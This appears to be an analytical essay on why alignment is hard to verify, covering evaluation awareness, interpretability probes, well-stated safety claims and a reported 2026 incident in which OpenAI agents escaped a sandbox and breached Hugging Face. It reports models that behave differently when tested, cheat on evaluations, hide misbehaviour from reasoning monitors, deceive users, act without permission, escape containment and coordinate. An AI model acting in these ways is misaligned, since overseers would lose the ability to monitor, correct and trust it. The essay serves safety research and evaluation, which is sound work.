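| Ordinary fault | 9% | 0.004% | 0.0004% |
| Misaligned but well behaved in tests | 1% | 100% | 1.1% |

The tests almost rule out the ordinary fault, but they leave the odds between the other two possibilities at 90 to 1. A million more clean tests wouldn't change those odds. To lower the 1.1% probability, the developers need another kind of evidence, such as a better understanding of training or a look inside the model.

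People also behave better when watched, yet we know that some people are honest because we have seen them when they thought nobody was looking, and we have long experience of how people turn out. Developers have much less experience of this kind with a new model. Arvan proposes treating AI systems as societies treat people, with policing and incentives. But relying on incentives requires knowing how a model will respond to them in new situations, and his argument, if it worked, would rule out that knowledge too.

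### What choices reveal about beliefs and goals

Bellot and colleagues assume conditions that favour the observer: the system always chooses the option it expects to work best, the observer can see the outcome the system is trying to improve, and the system correctly predicts the effects of its choices in the setting where it has been observed. Even then, the system's choices in a new setting may be impossible to predict.

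In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Of the patients it has treated, 40% have healthy blood pressure. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which gives all of them healthy blood pressure. The example includes two sets of beliefs the system might have about the world, and both fit every observation.

| Share of patients who recover | Treatment A | Treatment B |
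|---|---|---|
| Patients observed so far, on either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, on the first set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, on the second set of beliefs | 80% | 40% |

The system would give the new patients B under the first set of beliefs and A under the second. The observer can't tell which treatment it will choose, because nobody has seen what happens when the other 60% of patients have healthy blood pressure. The 40% who already have healthy blood pressure all recover on B, and half of them, or 20% of all patients, recover on A. If the system believes that, among the other 60%, B would cure none and A would cure all, it expects B to cure 40% of patients and A to cure 20% + 60% = 80%.

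Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out a choice exactly when some other choice is better even in this worst case. This can happen if the new situation was already common. Suppose that 90% of patients already had healthy blood pressure, and that 80% of all patients had it and recovered on B, compared with 10% on A. The system must then expect B to cure at least 80% of the new patients. It must expect A to cure at most 20%, which is the original 10% plus the 10% of patients whose blood pressure wasn't healthy before. The observer can therefore know that the system won't choose A, although nobody has yet seen it treat a patient on the second drug. So, provided that the assumptions hold, behaviour can reveal something about new situations, contrary to Arvan's conclusion. But if the system learns only that something about the patients has changed, and not how, the observer can't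 rule out any choice from its past behaviour.

Observing the system in several settings narrows down what it might believe, but some beliefs stay hidden however much anyone observes. Whatever the system does, it might believe that its decisions are perfectly fair, in the sense that a patient's sex or race made no difference to the outcome. Behaviour reveals a little more about what the system believes about harm. By the paper's definition, B harms a patient if A would have cured them and B doesn't. A cures 40% of the observed patients and B fails to cure 40%, so the system must believe that B harms between 0% and 40% of them. (The printed formula for harm seems to contain a mistake, since it implies that a treatment does harm when both treatments cure everybody.)

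The most important assumption for alignment is that the observer knows what the system is trying to improve. The system may instead have learned to pursue a stand-in for the outcome that doctors measure, such as its own notion of a patient's health. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, past behaviour again rules out nothing. Bellot and colleagues also consider a case where the stand-in has at least a 90% probability of being good when the measured outcome is good. In the system's estimation, B could then fall short of A by at most 64 percentage points, compared with 40 points when the observer knows the goal and 100 when the observer knows nothing about it. But the 90% figure is itself a claim about the system's goal, and the observer needs evidence other than behaviour to support it.

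### Tests that a model can recognise

Santos-Grueiro's theorem allows for models that behave differently when they are being tested. Each model can react to a signal that is more common in tests than in ordinary use. If two models behave identically under all the tested conditions but differ elsewhere, no analysis of the test results can tell them apart. The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. Both models give every possible test result the same probability, so no result favours either. The theorem doesn't show that any real model behaves differently outside tests, but if one did so while passing every test, more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal it. To demonstrate the problem, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model that complied perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when the prompt only implied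 one.

He also derives a limit on how far a model's behaviour in tests can differ from its behaviour in use. Let I be the amount of information that the model's input carries about whether it is in a test, measured in natural units, and suppose that tests and ordinary uses are equally common. For any behaviour, the gap between its probability in tests and its probability in use is at most

√(2 × I)

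Suppose the only difference between tests and ordinary use is a cue that appears in 55% of tests and 45% of ordinary uses. I is then about 0.005, so the gap is at most √0.01 = 0.1, or ten percentage points. A model that misbehaves whenever the cue is missing reaches this limit. It misbehaves in 55% of uses and 45% of tests, so testers would catch it at once. If tests were indistinguishable from use, I would be 0 and there would be no gap.

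The limit applies to how often a model misbehaves, not to how much damage it does. A model could cause a catastrophe in a situation that occurs once in a million uses and never in tests, yet that situation adds almost nothing to I.

This problem resembles the Moore sentence because in both cases trying to find something out can prevent developers from finding it out. They can't use a test to recreate the conditions in which nobody is testing the model. But they can't know a Moore sentence by any method, whereas a test misleads them only if the model reacts to it. They could in principle avoid the problem by observing the model without it noticing.

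With randomness switched off, a model gives the same answer to exactly the same input, whether in a test or in real use. Tests mislead when their inputs differ from real ones. Replaying past conversations, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT, removes many of these differences, but it can't cover situations that have never occurred. Arvan gives the example of a model with real control over critical infrastructure. For safety reasons, testers can only simulate that control, and a capable model may notice the simulation.

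### Measuring evaluation awareness

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's judgement, correct or not, that it is being tested. One way to measure it is to ask the model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models can tell records of evaluations from records of ordinary use much better than chance. But the question changes the model's input, so the answer shows what the model can recognise when asked, not what it had already recognised.

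Companies usually have a second model search the first one's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. They publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. This method misses any recognition that the model doesn't put into words. The UK AI Security Institute used both methods on two versions of Claude, with results that Anthropic published in the system card for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and that Donnelly and colleagues cite:

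| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified an evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being evaluated without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Spontaneous remarks about being tested fell by about four-fifths (second row), but a low rate of such remarks doesn't by itself show that a model is rarely aware of being tested. The first row doesn't prove that awareness rose, since judging a finished conversation is a different task from recognising a test while it is going on.

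The rate also depends on what counts as a remark. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) instructs its grading model to count "This could be a test to see if I'll make up information". It excludes a remark that a user is trying to get around the safety guidelines by describing a film scene, because suspecting a user is different from suspecting a test.

Models also suspect tests in ordinary conversations. Donnelly and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B, a model with published parameters, prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In 9.5% of cases, the model raised the possibility in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 14.0% for HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Some WildChat users were probably testing the chatbot themselves, so some of these suspicions were probably correct.

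Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes what a model does. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. It cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned a test refused more requests and got better safety scores. This is weak evidence of cause and effect, because a blatantly harmful request both looks like a test and deserves a refusal.

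Experiments that alter a model's awareness are more informative, and their results differ. Donnelly and colleagues describe several:

- Schoen and colleagues (2025), in a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, added or removed reasoning about evaluation and found that this changed how often models took covert actions.
- Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' internal activity. Safety-related behaviour shifted, but by different amounts and in different directions from model to model.
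- Knecht and colleagues (2026) added or removed remarks about evaluation in reasoning models with published parameters, and found at most small effects on the answers.

Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts that describe how evaluations work. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* reports that these models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. Donnelly and colleagues add that such knowledge may raise safety scores even if a model never mentions a test. Because these effects vary so much, evaluators can't correct a safety score by subtracting a standard allowance for evaluation awareness and would have to measure the effect for each model.

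### Looking inside the model

Internal evidence could distinguish models that behave identically in every test. To check whether a method of reading a model's internal activity works, researchers need a model whose hidden property they already know. They can train a model to have that property, and they call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it judged that a prompt was a test, without discussing this in its reasoning. They then checked whether three methods could use the model's internal activity to predict the sign before it appeared. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activity. The Jacobian Lens identifies words that the activity makes the model more likely to produce. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions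 about internal activity. None of the methods had been given information about what the sign meant.

Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a random prompt that led to the sign above a random prompt that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The table gives the score of the best version of each method on real conversations (WildChat), reasoning puzzles (BBH) and two sets of prompts for studying evaluation awareness.

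| | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian Lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

On Triggers, no method was clearly better than guessing. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because they are the best results from ten probes and 22 versions of the lens, tried at several points in the model's processing.

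When the researchers added another probe's pattern to the model's internal activity, the share of HarmBench answers with the sign rose from 5.0% to 40.8%. When they pushed the activity the opposite way, the share fell to 0.2%. Yet as a detector, the same probe had a median score of 0.485, no better than guessing. Researchers may therefore be able to change a behaviour by altering a model's internal activity without being able to tell when that behaviour is about to occur.

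The sign is an imperfect label. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but in only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench. Telling the model it was under evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%, so the sign is related to evaluation. But without being told this, the model mostly reacted to the format of exam questions, which matters less for alignment than suspecting a safety test.

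The study is also about whether a model recognises that it is being tested, which can vary from prompt to prompt. A hidden goal would be the same in every conversation, so investigators could combine evidence from many of them. The poor results for evaluation awareness therefore don't show that hidden goals are equally hard to find.

Good internal evidence would be valuable even if imperfect. In the invented example, 1,000 clean tests left a 1.1% probability that the model was misaligned but well behaved in tests. Suppose a detector flags 90% of such models and wrongly flags 5% of aligned ones. If it doesn't flag this model, the probability falls to about 0.12%. A detector that flags half of the misaligned models and half of the aligned ones would leave the probability at 1.1%.

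A clean reading gives the developers knowledge only if the detector responds to the goal itself. If it would have given the same reading for a misaligned model, their belief is true only by luck, as with the faulty logs. The detector's error rates must also hold for the model in question. Researchers can measure them on models with implanted goals, but a goal that arises in ordinary training may look different inside the model. What the detector reads must guide the model's choices both in new situations and in those where researchers calibrated the detector. The developers must not have trained the model to produce clean readings, because it could have learned to do so without changing its goal.

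These conditions don't demand certainty or mathematical proof, so a method could in principle meet them. But Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that any internal feature corresponds to robust alignment rather than to a rule of thumb that happens to work in tests.

### Aligned with what?

All of this assumes a target to compare the model's goal with. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann objects that human values and intentions don't provide a single, fixed target. People disagree with one another, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and their values change over time. Widely used AI systems may also change the values people use to judge them, which he calls "performative target shift".

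He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer in the year 2000. The system was aligned, judged by what people wanted and knew at the time. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, someone who judged by consequences would call it misaligned, though nothing about the system had changed. No test in 2000 could have shown that it was aligned by this second standard.

Großmann himself suggests a way around this problem, based on negligence law. Courts judge an action by what people could have known beforehand. Developers can similarly write down and date a target before they test a model. Whether the model is disposed to follow a policy published on 1 March, for example, doesn't depend on what people value later. Großmann accepts that developers can meet narrow targets under restricted conditions, and gives the example of limiting an agent to approved actions.

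Somebody still has to choose the target. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) propose choosing principles through a fair process, and Großmann answers that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair. This is a serious political difficulty, but it doesn't prevent anyone from knowing whether a model meets a target already chosen.

A narrow target is easier to check partly because it leaves out most of what people mean by alignment. A rule that the agent takes only approved actions covers just its behaviour, and software around the model can enforce it, as with the £100 spending limit. Whether the agent would follow the rule without enforcement depends on its disposition, and checking that raises the problem of the two goals again. An agent disposed to follow the list of approved actions and an agent disposed to obey whoever controls the servers will take the same actions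 for as long as the developers are in control.

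## What evaluation programmes can claim

Evaluators can report useful results despite the limits on proof and testing, but only if they word their claims carefully. A company that says its model "passed safety testing" leaves out most of what a reader needs to know, including which harms the testers looked for, which inputs they used, and whether the developers have changed the model since.

### Stating a result

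Other people can rely on a safety claim if it names six things:

- the property, such as "the answer doesn't contain the password"
- the domain, meaning the inputs and conditions that the claim covers
- the version of the model and of the software around it
- the method, including how much access the evaluators had
- the assumptions, such as that the grader recognises every leak
- the confidence, where the evidence is statistical

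The evaluators can then give one of three verdicts. A claim is violated if they have evidence that it is false, which for a universal claim means a single counterexample. It is established on the domain if they have a proof, an exhaustive check or, for a claim about a failure rate, enough tests. Otherwise it is open. (This scheme applies the limits described so far and isn't an official standard.)

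Here is how it works for the model with the password:

| Claim | What the evaluators did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 never reveals the password on a prompt in D. | Ran 10,000 random prompts from D and saw no leak | Open |
| Version 1 reveals the password on fewer than 0.03% of the prompts in D. | The same 10,000 runs | Established with 95% confidence, if the grader misses nothing |
| Version 1 never reveals the password on a prompt in D. | Ran x₀ and saw the password | Violated |
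| Version 2 never reveals the password on a prompt in D. | Ran x₀ again and saw no leak | Open |
| No answer shown to users of version 2 contains the exact password. | Proved that the filter deletes it | Established, if every answer goes through the filter |

The claim about the rate survives the leak on x₀, because one leaking prompt among 10^5000 is far below 0.03%.

Version 2 needs its own evaluation. If the developers trained it to refuse x₀ and it does, that shows little more than that the repair worked on that prompt.

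An open verdict is neither a pass nor a fail, so someone still has to decide whether to release the model. That decision depends on how much harm a violation could do. An open verdict might stop a release if it concerns help with biological weapons, but it needn't if it concerns rudeness.

Even finding a violation doesn't always settle whether a model is safe enough to release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems described this as a step back from GPT-6 Astra, which the company had released. The claim "the model never deceives a user" is probably false of both models, so the decision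 presumably depended on how often each model deceived users and how much it mattered. A claim about rates would have to state the rates and the limit the company was willing to accept.

### A poor goal and some better ones

As explained earlier, it is at least as hard for an evaluation programme to establish that a model has no undiscovered failure modes as to establish a universal safety claim.

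The goal is also vague about its domain. D is a definite set of prompts, but nobody has a definite set of possible failure modes. For example, if a model reveals its password in French and also spells it backwards, it is unclear whether that is one failure mode or two. The goal also gives no measure of progress. A team that searches less finds fewer failures, so its model can look safer than one that a better team has examined.

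Models sometimes fail in ways that evaluators had not listed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal trial of a model trained for long-running tasks. The trial revealed new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on these failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

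A programme can set goals that it can check, such as detecting a certain kind of failure within an hour or finding a certain share of planted flaws. Suppose a colleague trains 20 secret leaks into a copy of the model, and the testers find 16 of them. This suggests that they find about 80% of leaks. If the same search also found 40 leaks that nobody had planted, there are probably about 50 of those in total, so about 10 remain. This estimate assumes that the planted leaks are as hard to find as the others, which the colleague can't guarantee.

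### Estimating what two teams missed

Two teams can make a similar estimate without planting anything, using the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose that team A finds 40 failures in a model and team B, working separately, finds 30. When they compare lists, 12 failures are on both. Team A therefore found 12 of team B's 30 failures, or 40%. If it found the same share of all the failures, its own 40 are 40% of the total N:

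N ≈ (40 × 30)/12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different failures, which leaves about 42 that neither team found.

Chance alone makes this figure uncertain. The estimated total would be 133 if the teams had shared 9 failures, and 80 if they had shared 15. A standard formula gives a 95% range of roughly 65 to 130 for the total, so about 7 to 70 failures could still be undiscovered.

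The method also assumes that the searches are independent, so that team B is as likely to find a failure that team A found as one that team A missed. If both teams start from the same published collection of attacks, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If they divide the work, with one testing in English and the other in French, their findings will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high.

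Even teams that never communicate can go wrong if some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose the model really has 250 failures, of which 50 are easy to find and 200 are hard:

| | Easy failures | Hard failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Team A finds | 30 (60%) | 10 (5%) | 40 |
| Team B finds | 20 (40%) | 10 (5%) | 30 |
| Both find | 12 | 0.5 on average | 12.5 |

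The formula gives (40 × 30)/12.5 = 96. The teams would report about 38 failures still to be found, when the real number is about 190. They may not be able to tell from their lists that anything is wrong, because the totals look just like those in the first example. The estimate also leaves out failures that neither team could ever find, such as those that appear only in a language nobody on either team speaks.

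This error matters because some failures are usually easier to find than others. If the teams are otherwise independent, it is safer to treat the estimate as a rough minimum. The estimate also assumes that the model stays the same during both searches and that the teams agree on what counts as the same failure. If they count every rewording of a prompt as a new failure, they may find none in common, and the formula would then divide by zero.

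If the assumptions hold, the developers have good evidence of roughly how many failures remain but don't know which they are, as with the script that counted three leaks but deleted the prompts. The estimate can help them decide whether to keep searching, but it doesn't help them repair the remaining failures or show whether those failures are trivial or catastrophic.

Anthropic has made a comparison that resembles the first half of this procedure. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal, set in February 2026, of developing an internal method for getting past the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. The method was meant to be at least as good as the combined efforts of all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such methods. The company built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from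 20 April to 11 September, and recorded the goal as complete in October.

The goal names a property, a method and a standard of comparison, so an outsider can tell what completing it means. But the standard was which side's findings were more substantial overall, which measures how good a search is without measuring how much it missed. Estimating how much was missed would require the number of findings both sides shared. The estimate would probably be too low, because a weakness that is obvious to hundreds of people is likely to be obvious to an automated system too.

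### A sandbox that had passed its tests

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI shows the risk of treating an open claim as established. The company was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models ran as agents in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. Kang and Kim report that OpenAI described the sandbox as tested and validated. The agents still got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

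OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates. The relevant claim is that the agents can reach the internet only in ways OpenAI permits. The agents got out through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. The verdicts in the table apply the scheme above and are not OpenAI's.

| Date | What happened | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the package service, and an internal team noticed some forbidden access. | Violated |
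| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a security evaluation and advised that the run need not stop. | Violated |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the package service. It shut down the affected copy and closed the weaknesses it had found. | Open for the repaired system |
| 7 July | The security evaluations resumed. | Open |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through a different flaw, which nobody had known about. | Violated |

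Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day.

Each earlier test that the sandbox passed was evidence that it blocked one way out, for the agents and configuration in that test. The repairs of early July gave OpenAI reason to believe that it had closed the weaknesses it had just found. Neither the tests nor the repairs showed that every path between the agents and the internet was blocked. Kang and Kim point out that if engineers can list all the paths, they can check each one, and the remaining risk is that the list doesn't match the system as built.

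Evaluation results also depend on which version of a model was tested. Some of the agents that escaped in July had gone through training during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet through the package service, so results from before that training were about different models. A result about a single agent may not apply to a group, and in July the agents shared what they found. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann argues more generally that alignment does not compose, so systems that are each aligned can still form a harmful collective.

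All of this could in principle have been known, and people at OpenAI already knew some of it. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise that this was happening or why it mattered. Whether "the developers" knew therefore depends on which developers one means. OpenAI concedes, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

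OpenAI later tested its new monitoring system on a recording of the incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the system would have caught that incident. It is weaker evidence that the system would catch others, because OpenAI already knew what this one looked like, and recorded agents can't change their behaviour in response to a monitor.

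In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. This real escape was a better test of the system because nobody had designed the system around it, though one success doesn't establish a detection rate.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The review had found several more vulnerabilities, one of which could have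 let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. An outsider could therefore conclude that the old system's monitoring did not cover every action, but could not tell whether the new system's did.

### Safety cases and official requirements

After the incident, OpenAI began to ask for written arguments as well as tests. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured, defensible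 argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They trace the practice to safety-critical industries.

A safety case covers much of what a well-stated claim requires. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers first draw a boundary between the system and its environment. If they draw it too narrowly, they overlook risks they are responsible for. They then state the operating conditions under which the system is supposed to be safe, which correspond to the domain. They usually consider only the system's intended use, which is not enough for a language model because attackers use it too.

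A safety case for training cannot be about one fixed version of the model, because the parameters keep changing. Developers can test saved copies during the run, but the next copy may behave differently. Only the arguments about the sandbox, the monitors and the staff can stay valid throughout the run. OpenAI seems to accept this, explaining in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when alignment is less certain.

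The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) describes the September guidelines in more detail. Several of them protect the evidence itself:

- Developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels of this at which they stop.
- The automated graders that reward the model should not see its step-by-step reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to hide things from the monitors that do.
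- Records of what agents did should go into storage that nobody can alter afterwards, which would guard against the problem of the faulty logs.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out the deployment of the finished model. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Long doubts that engineers know how to apply the method to advanced AI. He thinks they soon run into unsolved scientific questions about how agents work, which careful documentation won't resolve.

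By November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. At each stage, the company evaluates whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". Readers can check this judgement only if the company also states how much risk it accepts.

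OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses the risks covered by the European Union's AI Act and California's law on frontier models. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to models deployed internally, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. The model behind most of the July incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so even a complete assessment of every released model could have missed it.

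Tests can also fail to measure what evaluators think they measure. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026), a DeepLearning.AI article, the UK AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested tried to cheat in its security evaluations, at rates between 8% and 14%. This contradicts the claim that the models attempt such tasks only by permitted means. A model that copies an answer may also look more skilful than it is, so evaluators who don't check for cheating could report scores that are too high.

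Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026) reports on a paper that Anthropic published on 13 November, which argued that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A model might refuse a harmful request at first but comply after the user has gradually changed the context. Even an accurate refusal rate for single prompts therefore doesn't establish how the model will behave over a whole conversation. Sharma's *AI Security and Guardrails Take Focus at AI Safety Connect* (2026) notes a related concern from the International AI Safety Report 2026, that models may perform safely in controlled evaluations but behave differently in wider use.

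### Building only what comes with a proof

People who accept that most important safety claims about leading models are unresolved still disagree about what to do. Kang and Kim think engineers should build any system containing an agent so that its safety is proved before deployment. Melo and colleagues want developers to use only models assembled from parts with proven properties. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a broader programme called "guaranteed safe AI". It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification.

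Programmers have proved that some ordinary software, including an operating system kernel and a compiler, meets its specifications, and Kang and Kim cite both examples. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model, and for most harms nobody has a specification that the model could be proved to meet. A proof that relies on a model of the world also doesn't cover effects that the world model leaves out.

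The approach is more promising for the software around an AI system. "No agent can send data out of this network" is a claim about a limited number of connections, and engineers can write it down exactly. Kang and Kim point out that OpenAI had no such specification in July, so a verifier had nothing to check.

Even there, a proof may require a less useful system. OpenAI gave its agents the package service because some of their work needed it. Melo and colleagues acknowledge the same trade-off in one of their proposals, which restricts what a model can do by penalising it for running beyond a time limit. A perfectly sealed agent would be safe in one respect, but it is useful only if someone reads its answers, and a proof about network connections doesn't cover what those answers lead people to do.

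### Accepting a limited risk

For now, OpenAI is continuing with several layers of protection, so that if one fails another may prevent or limit the harm. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring layer. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The company aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

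Großmann also treats safety as continuing risk control rather than a property verified once, which makes sense because models, users and attackers change. But the approach depends on how small the remaining risk is, which is hard to calculate. Suppose that each of three safeguards misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of them get past all three. If the same trick defeats every safeguard, 10% do. Independence is no safer an assumption here than it was for the two teams, because a capable agent may look for a weakness that the safeguards share. OpenAI's incident report accordingly lists independence among the requirements for security controls.

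Großmann himself collects evidence that monitoring can fail:

- Ball and colleagues (2026) constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.
- Kale and colleagues (2026) found that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know that someone is observing them.
- Baker and colleagues (2025), among others, found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can encourage it to conceal misbehaviour.

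The result on filters relies on specially built models, so it rules out a filter that works for every model but not one that works well for a particular model. The other two findings are more worrying in practice because ordinary training and use could produce the effects they describe.

How quickly monitoring raises an alert also matters. In July more than a day passed between the escape and the breach, so an alert within half an hour would have left time to intervene. A password, however, is leaked as soon as the model answers. Monitoring after the fact can limit harm that builds up over hours, but a safeguard against instant and irreversible harm has to act before the model's output reaches anyone.

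### Refraining

Others conclude that developers shouldn't build models they can't verify are safe. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that warns of extinction from AI, as saying that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone solves the alignment problem. He objects that this treats alignment as a problem people can solve once and for all.

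Impossibility theorems are a weak basis for this position. Melo and colleagues cite a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy that compiles many such results, but they describe the results as applying to arbitrary AI systems, which leaves open whether anyone can verify a particular one. If "verify" means "prove", the rule would forbid every large language model in use, including those used only for low-risk tasks such as writing film reviews.

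The argument for refraining is stronger without the theorems. Its supporters then need to show only that nobody yet knows whether the model is safe and that a mistake could be terrible enough to make waiting the better choice. They don't have to prove that safety is unknowable. In the invented example of the model that passed 1,000 tests, a 1.1% chance of hidden misalignment remained. Users of a chatbot might accept that, but few people would board a plane with a 1.1% chance of crashing.

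Waiting has drawbacks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) argues that advanced models can help defenders find and fix security flaws before attackers exploit them, and that this advantage may be temporary. A company that waits alone may also fall behind its competitors.

OpenAI has nevertheless moved some way towards restraint. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building anything more powerful. OpenAI mentioned the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common rules.

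The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To decide where it applies, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity is easy to measure, and developers can use it without first settling whether a model is aligned. But the link between perplexity and how hard a model is to monitor is an assumption that needs testing. Evaluators also can't judge whether developers can reliably monitor a model until someone specifies a domain, a model version and a detection rate.
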